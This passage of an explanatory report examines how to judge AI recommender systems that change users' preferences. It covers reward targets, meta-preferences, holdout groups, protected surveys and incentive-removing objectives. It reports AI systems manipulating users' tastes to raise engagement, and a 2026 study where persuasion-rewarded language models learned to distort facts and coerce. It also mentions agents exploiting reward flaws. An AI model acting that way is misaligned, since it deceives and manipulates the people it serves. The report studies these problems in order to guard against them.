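Pettigrew himself starts from the idea that people choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as the head of a group chooses for its members. To value an outcome, they should take a weighted average of how much each self in that outcome values it. They may set the weights themselves, but every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and a self that will bear most of the consequences may be owed more. A nudge is then legitimate if these averages favor it both before and after the nudge.

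Suppose the man gives three-quarters of the weight to his present self and one quarter to his future self. Before he decides, the averages are:

Happy Parent, adopting: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free

Unhappy Parent, adopting: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for remaining child-free

The nudge now fails in Unhappy Parent, because the average includes the drop from 128 to 12. It passes in Happy Parent, and Pettigrew accepts this, although he first presented the case as one where the original test gives the wrong answer. After adopting, the man will still favor parenthood as long as he then gives his present self more weight than his past self.

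The result in Happy Parent depends heavily on the figure of 128. Even if the man gave his future self only 4 percent of the weight, adopting would average 12.8 and still be the better option. If the scale stopped at 15, adopting would average only 9.75 with the original weights, and the nudge would fail. The method therefore protects people from changes that leave them miserable, but not from changes that leave them enthusiastic. Tuning for approval tends to produce enthusiasm, so a company could pass this test by making its users enthusiastic enough about the feed.

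Pettigrew notes that people often give less weight to a self they don't identify with. After ten years of the feed, a viewer may hardly recognize the modest person she was, and so discount that person's objections. Many people have also never thought about how much weight to give their different selves. Pettigrew would allow nudging such people only if there is strong evidence that they would have set the weights in the nudge's favor, both before and after it.

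Pettigrew adds this condition to stop governments from shaping their citizens' aims at will. By a common liberal standard, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. That standard would not stop such a government, because the citizens it had nudged would endorse their aims. Pettigrew suggests that the danger may extend to any actor with very significant power over a person's life, which could include a company whose feed most adults watch every day.

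### Six more training targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score an AI system's actions when the person who evaluates them can change. Two of these, real-time reward and final reward, use evaluations from a person whom the system may already have changed. The other six are attempts to limit or avoid this.

| Target | What the system should do | Strength | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
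| Initial reward | Maximize the total value of its actions, all judged by the person as they were at the start | It can't raise its score just by making the person easier to please | It may hold people to views they would have outgrown, or push them into lives they come to hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | Maximize total value, judging each step by the tastes the person would probably have had by then without the system | People's standards can develop | Designers must guess how people would have changed, and undesirable influence may still score well |
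| Constrained real-time reward | Maximize total value as judged at each moment, using only policies that leave people's development as it would have been without the system | It rules out influence entirely | Inaction may be the only policy left |
| Myopic reward | Maximize the value of the next action alone, as judged now | Influence that pays off only later earns nothing | Clickbait can still win, and the system is less capable |
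| Privileged reward | Maximize total value, judged throughout by the one set of values that designers consider correct | It works well if they choose well | They must decide whose values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Use only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as inaction, and among these choose one that no other beats for some version without being worse for another | No version of the person would rather the system did nothing | A single objecting version is enough to block a policy |

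The name ParetoUD combines "Pareto efficient", economists' term for the condition on the final choice, with "unambiguously desirable", the paper's term for policies that every version likes at least as much as inaction.

### Why the earlier self can't simply decide

Initial reward seems right for natural Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. But Bob might already be a believer when he starts using the system. The best policy under initial reward is then to show him conspiracy content all the time. If he happened to lose his belief, the system would keep showing him that content and convert him again, because it would still score its actions by the wishes he started with. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

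Updating the target wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob the believer would give the same answers again. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. If he currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later.

Giving the earlier self authority can also be bad for someone whose original wish was reasonable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. He would rate each step of that life at −10, but his new ratings wouldn't count.

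A system that ignores people's later opinions can still have an incentive to change people. In the poet's case, the assistant can satisfy his old ambition only by turning him into someone who no longer has it. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases in which the later person is arbitrarily unhappy. Natural-shifts reward doesn't protect the poet either. It uses the standards he would have had without the assistant, and since he would have kept his ambition, those are the standards he began with.

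Odysseus was right to let his earlier judgment override his later one, but his order applied only during a short danger he could predict, whereas the poet's ambition covers the rest of his life. An earlier judgment therefore deserves the most authority when it concerns a limited period and a temptation the person can foresee.

### Standards from a world without the system

Natural-shifts reward avoids some lock-in by letting people's standards develop as they would have anyway. Suppose the feed could show a viewer a clip of someone performing his life for an audience. By her tastes of ten years ago, the clip is worth −2 to her, and by her present tastes it is worth 6. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that she would have kept her old tastes without the feed, and a 20 percent chance that her friends or other media would have given her the new ones. The clip then scores

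0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 6 = −0.4

so the feed shouldn't show it. If the chances were 70 and 30 percent, the score would be +0.4, and it should. The result depends on an estimate of how this viewer would have changed in a world that nobody has observed.

Even if the estimate were perfect, the preferences she would have had without the feed might still be a poor guide. If her town would have taught her to despise foreigners, natural-shifts reward would score what she sees according to that attitude. It also gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about. An effective language tutor would teach students to enjoy novels they could never otherwise have read, but natural-shifts reward would score those novels as if the students still couldn't read them.

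Constrained real-time reward is stricter, because the tutor would have to leave its students exactly as they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples, the only policy this target allows is inaction.

Privileged reward would avoid the limits of any actual person's opinion. One version, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would use the values people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could discover such values, if they exist at all. Inferring them from behavior would require correcting for every human error, and existing methods may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Asking people directly would require first putting them in an ideal state of mind, which, by one philosopher's description of the ideal observer, includes being omniscient.

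### Requiring every possible self to agree

ParetoUD extends the idea of asking both before and after to cover every version of the person that the system could bring about. This rule would protect the poet, because the version of him who hates poetry could block the plan.

The rule also blocks much else. In Bob's case it allows the system only to do nothing, since natural Bob objects to conspiracy content. But Diana's numbers match Bob's, so the rule also forbids her AI trainer from nudging her to exercise, no matter how glad she would be afterward.

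The rule can forbid a policy because of the preferences of a version of the person who never comes to exist. Suppose natural Bob values photos of restored boats at 30 and inaction at 10, while influenced Bob would value the photos at −150 and inaction at −100. A service that showed only boat photos would never turn natural Bob into influenced Bob, and natural Bob would be pleased with it. The rule still forbids the service if the system could have created influenced Bob through some other policy, because influenced Bob would prefer inaction.

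The rule is strict, but it doesn't prevent the outcome in Unhappy Parent. If inaction means that the man isn't nudged and remains child-free, both of his selves prefer the nudge, by 128 to 120 and by 12 to 8. Like the before-and-after test, the rule compares options within each self and doesn't count a fall in value from one self to the next. An assessor who relied on it would also have to check whether people had become less satisfied overall.

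### Asking people how they want to change

None of these options uses what people think about changing. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without this information. A *meta-preference* is a preference about a preference, such as the wish not to enjoy a film that is a guilty pleasure. People also have wishes about their future preferences. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Finally, people care how their preferences change, and may welcome change through learning or practice but object to manipulation.

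These wishes could solve part of the lock-in problem. Under initial reward, a recipe app would never suggest mushrooms to someone who dislikes them. Given his wish to acquire the taste, it could start him on a mild soup. A recommender could also use such wishes to leave alone the tastes that people want to keep. But people can ask only for changes they can imagine, so many good changes would still be missing, such as coming to love a kind of music they have never heard.

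Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and request consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. The system could also show users the tastes it has inferred. If it inferred from someone's viewing that he liked musicals from the 1970s, he could reply that what he watched was an exception.

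A warning would work best for an item with a strong and predictable effect. The feed changed its viewers through thousands of clips, none of which did much alone, so asking for consent before each clip would be tedious and would miss the total effect. A company could instead ask viewers about the overall direction of change, but only if it had measured that direction. Viewers might also be unable to judge a transformative change in advance, since they don't yet know what it would be like.

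Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences, and then change their tastes with their apparent permission. They don't know how easy this would be. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, because a fast-food restaurant can change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But ten years of daily exposure might change that wish too. In the country with the video feed, meta-preferences would already have changed, because people who admire performers often want to become more like them.

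There is little evidence on how many people have firm wishes of this kind. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, large or small, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replied that this was a very low bar, and that the question opened with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where about 3,000 a week, or 1 in 900, pressed a button that locked them out of their accounts for a fixed period. That figure may miss many people who would like to stop but never press the button. But those who press it give up access to their accounts for a time, so pressing it is better evidence of a wish than agreeing with a survey question.

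A wish of this kind is most useful if someone recorded it before the exposure began. Like any earlier judgment, it may hold people to views they have since outgrown for good reasons, but it at least records which changes they thought they would welcome.

### Matching the judgment to the purpose

The best choice depends on what the judgment is for. When people ask an assistant to help them resist a temptation they foresee, as Alice did with unhealthy food, their earlier judgment should have priority, preferably with a date on which they can reconsider. Tutors and personal trainers are meant to change their clients, so it makes more sense to ask clients beforehand how they want to change and to check afterward that they are not worse off in other ways. ParetoUD would be too strict for either service. It suits decisions where a mistake would be hard to reverse and inaction does little harm,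 such as whether a company may try to alter a whole population's values.

An engineer who needs a target for a feed might choose a myopic one and deal with clickbait separately. Myopic reward doesn't help someone judge a change that has already happened, because it was designed to choose the next post. For the survey about the video feed, the most informative comparison is with the judgment viewers would have reached without the feed. That judgment may also be mistaken, but the company's tests did not select it. Pettigrew's weighted average could then help an assessor who accepts that the viewers' present values should count for something, provided she limits how much enthusiasm alone can add.

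Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight targets either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They reach this conclusion even while assuming that designers know every version of a person's preferences and how each would arise, so better data alone wouldn't remove the difficulty. Designers must either allow only unambiguously good changes, and often do nothing, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

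## How to collect judgments the system has not shaped

An assessor can only estimate what a viewer would think of the change if she had never used the feed. One way is to ask similar people who did not use it. Another is to ask the viewer herself beforehand and again after a long break from the feed. Each method removes a different part of the feed's influence, and most require planning before the change begins.

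### Write down the standards first

Before a new version goes out, the assessor asks a random sample of users what would make them glad or sorry, in a few years, to have used it. The answers should be concrete enough to check, such as having more close friends. The assessor dates the answers and stores them where product teams can't see or edit them. These records help the assessor distinguish a change in people's lives from a change in how they judge their lives. A viewer who wanted more close friends and now has fewer has lost something by her earlier standard, even if she no longer minds.

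An assessor who asks for people's judgments only at the end can miss their earlier objections. *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024) describes a bank that redesigned its dashboard. Most people who tested the new version liked it, but many customers objected after its release. The product team persuaded management to keep it because it brought in more business, and hoped that customers would get used to it. Satisfaction later returned to its old level, which the paper calls a success. A survey at that point would have shown that customers were satisfied, but not that many had objected.

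Written standards are a poor guide if people failed to foresee what would matter to them, or if an earlier version of the feed had already shaped what they wrote. The assessor can look for earlier influence by comparing long-time users with newcomers of similar age and background. Asking the questions may also change people. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering. To account for this, the assessor can question only a random half of the participants beforehand. If the two halves later judge the change differently, the questionnaire probably affected those who answered it.

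### Keep some people off the system

A company creates a holdout group by keeping randomly chosen people off a system, or off one version of it. The holdout group and everyone else live through the same elections and recessions, so any large difference in their later answers probably comes from the system.

Some platforms have kept such groups for years. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). Facebook has withheld ads from a random 0.5 percent of users (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared 53,083 users with and without ads, in an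 experiment that had run for nine years, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

Most company tests are far shorter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who put the typical length at three days to three months. They thought effects rarely change direction later. In 95 percent of 200 Netflix tests, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

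The exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and pages full of ads had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. These results concern engagement, and there is little reason to expect people's judgments of their own values to settle any faster.

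A holdout group can fail if the company creates it from existing users, because the system has already influenced them, including, as Milli and colleagues point out, through the accounts it led them to follow. It can also fail because people quit, which changes the mix of remaining users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that this shift can make a test look like a success while the change being tested does permanent damage. Unequal dropout between the groups is a warning sign of this problem.

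The product also changes during a long experiment. After ten years, a holdout group shows the combined effect of every version of the feed, but not which version was responsible. The combined effect is what someone assessing a ten-year change needs to know.

### Survey people without acting on the answers

A survey is protected if nobody uses its answers to train a model, choose between versions or reward a team. This removes the particular reason for distrust described in the five steps, because the company hasn't selected for the answers. An outside body should run the survey and include people who have stopped using the service.

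Meta has run large surveys whose questions could serve as models, though the surveys don't show how to protect judgments from the system's influence. Its "tracking reach of integrity problems" survey asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. The answers to such questions depend less on people's standards than answers about satisfaction do, although a user's idea of what counts as bullying can also shift. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also describes a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general well-being between users with a new ranking and a six-month holdout group.

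A protected survey needs many participants. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. By the usual formula, a study needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A smaller survey that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

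### Ask again after a break

Some approval lasts only as long as the exposure does. For instance, many people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks valued it less afterward. To measure this effect, the assessor chooses at random who takes a break and pays enough that even attached users agree.

A *crossover* design can show whether leaving the algorithmic feed reverses the effects of joining it, which the 2023 experiment on X could not. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers used software to restrict each participant on X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. They later switched everyone to the other feed, and surveyed participants along the way.

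A viewer who takes a break from the feed still has the friends, habits and career she acquired through it. If the break is too short, her answers may mostly reflect the irritation of giving something up. The assessor should ask her several times during the break. If her answers are still changing between the fourth and eighth weeks, an eight-week break was too short.

### Ask people who never used it

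People who never used the feed can judge the same change by standards they didn't get directly from the feed. But they have to learn about the change from someone's description, and they may be ignorant of its benefits or prejudiced against it. The assessor can give half of them a description written by people who welcome the change and the other half one written by critics. If the two halves answer very differently, their judgments depend mostly on the description.

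Both accounts should rely on measurements where possible, because users can misjudge their own culture. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment on the social network Bluesky that compared different kinds of feed over the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Feeds ranked by engagement made users worse at perceiving social norms. Someone with such a feed might sincerely report that everyone now admires performers when most people don't.

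### A worked example

In a hypothetical study of the video feed, an assessor compares three groups of 2,000 people, assigned at random before the feed's launch. One group uses the feed throughout. Another uses it for the same length of time and then stops for eight weeks, and a holdout group never uses it. All three groups judge the same change in what people admire.

| Group | Share who endorse the change |
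|---|---|
| Exposed, still using the feed | 78% |
| Exposed, after eight weeks away | 55% |
| Held out | 41% |

The gap between the exposed group and the holdout group is 78 − 41 = 37 points. Its 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 2,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 2,000) ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 points, so chance in drawing the samples can't explain the gap. Missing answers could matter more. If 200 people in the exposed group had not replied, the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from about 70 to 80 percent, depending on what they would have said.

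The feed therefore greatly raised endorsement, but the gap doesn't show that the extra endorsement is mistaken. Three explanations remain possible.

- *Produced approval.* The feed changed people's standards, and they judge the change by the new ones. Part of this wears off during the break, which accounts for the drop of 23 points. The other 14 points come from standards that have changed more lastingly.
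- *Knowledge gained by experience.* Exposed people have learned something that the holdout group hasn't, for instance that showing a talent is a good way to make friends. This could explain the 37 points. It doesn't explain the drop of 23 points well, because people seldom lose such knowledge in eight weeks.
- *Fading memory.* People on a break remember the benefits less vividly, so they endorse the change less. This could explain the drop, but not the low figure in the holdout group, whose members have no experience to forget.

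Missing knowledge and fading memory together explain the figures about as well as produced approval does. To test these explanations, the assessor could give part of the holdout group detailed evidence of what exposed people say they learned. If their endorsement rose from 41 to 60 percent, missing knowledge might account for about half of the gap, unless the evidence persuaded them in some other way. She could also show people taking a break from the feed the diaries they kept while using it. If these reminders brought endorsement back to 78 percent, fading memory would be the better explanation for the drop. Produced approval would be the better explanation if people remembered the benefits but no longer cared about them.

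The written standards help with the 14 points that remain. Suppose most exposed people said at the start that they would welcome the change only if it brought them closer friendships. If those friendships have since grown closer, a standard set before the feed supports the lasting endorsement. If the friendships have declined, people must be endorsing the change for some other reason, and the assessor can ask them what it is.

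### Predicting shifts and penalizing them

These procedures detect an influence after it has happened. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to predict it before a company releases a new recommender. A model learns from past records of what users saw and what they chose. It estimates each user's present tastes, predicts a choice from the next set of items, and updates its estimate. By repeating these steps with a recommender that nobody has used yet, the model can simulate how that recommender would change people's tastes.

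The method then scores each chosen item by three sets of tastes: those the user would have under the new recommender, those she started with, and those she would have developed if she had seen random items. The third set is a practical stand-in for the natural shifts discussed earlier. Suppose a clip scores 6 by her new tastes but 1 and 2 by the other two sets, for a total of 9. A clip that scores 4 by all three totals 12, so the recommender should choose it. In effect, the total penalizes the system for moving people to tastes that make its choices look better than they otherwise would.

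The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. Each taste was a direction measured in degrees, and users' tastes started near 130 degrees. At every step, users moved toward tastes that would be easier to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their present ones. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The model learned from 7,500 records of ten steps each. The researchers compared recommenders that looked only one step ahead with recommenders that planned over the long term.

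| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' tastes into a single region and got the most engagement, but its choices were worth about nothing when judged by users' initial tastes. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to what they would have been without the recommender's influence. Engagement was about 30 percent lower, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept voluntarily.

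Those results assume full knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the true total, from 3.36 to 15.52. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender look much less harmful than it was.

The simulation was designed so that the recommender could do better by changing people, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders change them. The method also infers tastes from choices among items, which may not reveal a change in what someone admires. Random items aren't a neutral baseline either, since *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that people tend to follow even random recommendations.

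### Removing the incentive instead

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing people, even if it still changes them by accident. They don't try to measure which shifts are safe. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

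They explain the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push him into a river, which earns nothing by itself, and then take the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him because 0 + 10 is more than 1.

Under a *path-specific objective*, the agent scores each plan as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part of the world, in this case the person's position:

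ordinary score = reward(action, delicate state after that action)

path-specific score = reward(action, delicate state after a default action)

Pushing him now earns the agent nothing, because the calculation treats him as still on the path afterward, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the actual state of the world.

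The same calculation would protect Bob. If the system has to score every showing of conspiracy theories by the tastes of natural Bob, four showings earn 4 × (−100) = −400 points instead of 200, so doing nothing scores higher. If his friends later convinced him of the theories, a system that starts each calculation from his present tastes would begin showing them to him, while a system that uses initial reward still would not.

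Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as the delicate part. Across 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more computing time. Some drift remained because it is built into the simulation. An accurate recommender changed readers faster than a random one because it repeatedly showed them the same topics.

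Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where accidental influence is harmless, a condition called *stability* that is hard to prove, according to the paper. A feed that people watch for an hour a day may well not meet it. The score also depends on what people's tastes would have been after a different action. Experiments alone can't establish this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. And if a company keeps selecting versions by their ratings in tests, it can bring back the incentive that training removed.

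### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended both approaches, mostly without testing them on people's values. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to look only one step ahead, but adds to its reward an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent relies on the overseer for foresight, so it doesn't learn to pursue elaborate plans that the overseer can't follow. The paper is about agents that exploit flaws in their reward. Applied to a feed, the method would help only if the feed had not changed the overseers' standards.

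*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far, and how fast, a system may move people's preferences away from a baseline. The total limit applies to the sum of the gaps at every step. A feed that kept viewers 2 points from the baseline for twelve monthly steps would therefore count as 24 points toward the limit, even though the gap never grew. The proposal also requires people to endorse the result at the end. The final Alice would meet that condition, so protection depends mostly on the limits on influence. The paper leaves open how to choose the baseline, but suggests that a human tutor might be the baseline for an AI tutor.

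A recent experiment gives reason to doubt that good examples can replace such limits. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), language models earned reward for how far they shifted another party's beliefs, and they learned to distort facts and to coerce. Training some models first on 200 cases of honest persuasion helped at the start, but they soon went back to the same tactics as training continued. The paper also tests a penalty on the tactics, which restricts how a system persuades rather than how far it shifts people's beliefs.

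### When managers choose products by the protected survey

A platform can optimize for survey results even if it leaves them out of its ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues say a platform can pursue a measure in four places: the formula, decisions to launch features, a team's goals for the next six to twelve months, and company-wide goals. Two platforms at their workshop used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress. Similarly, Huszár and colleagues disclose that Twitter had used differences between its holdout group and the comparison group to improve its ranking.

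Suppose, as in the earlier model, that approval is the sum of benefit and shift, and that the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each quarter, managers compare 20 versions of the feed and keep the one with the best survey result. On average, the winner scores about 2.6 points above the mean, of which 1.3 are benefit and 1.3 are shift. If the gains accumulate, the survey score rises by about 26 points over ten quarters, but only half of that rise is benefit.

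Managers could instead use the survey only as a veto, rejecting the worst tenth of versions and choosing among the rest on unrelated grounds. Each round would then add only about 0.14 points of shift, but also only about 0.14 points of benefit. A company that doesn't use its survey to choose versions gives up improvements, so good managers will be tempted to use it. If the survey reveals serious harm, they should act on it, then stop citing the question that revealed it as independent evidence and let the assessor write a new one.

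Secrecy alone won't protect a survey. A company can ask its own users the same questions and train a model to predict the answers, as Meta did for Reels. Teams can also optimize for a metric that predicts the protected result. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, engagement after 7 days correlated with engagement after 60 days in past tests, so a team sends notifications every 7 days to raise the first number, which breaks the correlation.

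A platform can also optimize the wording of its questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that it can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Most people would probably welcome a question chosen to track misinformation, but a company could also choose the question that makes its feed look best.

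The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 policy report *Better Feeds* would require platforms to continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least twelve months, publish the combined results and have them independently audited. Platforms would also have to disclose the measures they use to judge their product teams. That disclosure would help most here, because outsiders could see whether teams were being judged on the survey. But managers could use the published results too, so an auditor should keep some questions unpublished. If answers to the published questions improve year after year while answers to the unpublished ones and the judgments of unexposed people stay flat, the platform is probably optimizing for the survey.

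### When the holdout group changes too

People in a holdout group have friends, employers and children who use the feed. Huszár and colleagues write that Twitter's control group "can never be isolated" from personalization, because its members see posts that other users share. They expect this contact to shrink the differences between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect. Creators also adapt to the algorithm. If it rewards display, they produce more of it, and people with chronological feeds see it too.

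A comparison within a culture may show less of a feed's effect the more the feed has changed that culture. Suppose that 20 percent of people admired performers before the feed existed, and that ten years later 75 percent of its users do, as do 45 percent of the holdout group. The experiment shows an effect of 30 points. But if the feed also caused the rise in the holdout group by changing the surrounding culture, its full effect is 55 points. In the worked example, the 41 percent who endorsed the change without using the feed may owe part of that view to neighbors who did use it.

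Chatbots can have the same effect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's opinions and reinforce them by repeating them in later conversations. Someone who never uses a chatbot will still hear these opinions from colleagues who do. According to the paper, such influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

Written standards from before the launch can reveal the problem by showing how far the holdout group has moved, but they can't identify the cause, since a recession or a war might have had the same effect. One remedy is to hold out whole towns, so that most of a person's neighbors are unexposed too. This makes the study much less precise, because people in one town tend to think alike. If each group of 2,000 consisted of 200 people from each of ten towns, and answers within a town had a correlation of 0.05, each group would give only as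 much precision as about 183 independent people. The margin of error on the 37-point gap would grow from 2.8 to about 9 points.

The assessor can also vary how many people in each town get the feed. Suppose that among people without it, 25 percent endorse the change in towns where a tenth of residents use the feed, 35 percent where half do, and 45 percent where nine-tenths do. Endorsement rises by 2.5 points for every additional tenth of residents, so a straight-line trend implies 22.5 percent in a town with no users. This estimate is closer to a judgment the feed has not shaped than the answer of any single holdout group. But the trend may not stay straight below a tenth, where there are no data, and the estimate still includes any influence that reaches every town equally, such as a national broadcaster that has started to hire performers. People in a country without the feed would avoid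 that influence too, but they would judge the change by the standards of a different culture, and if the feed succeeds, there may be few such countries.
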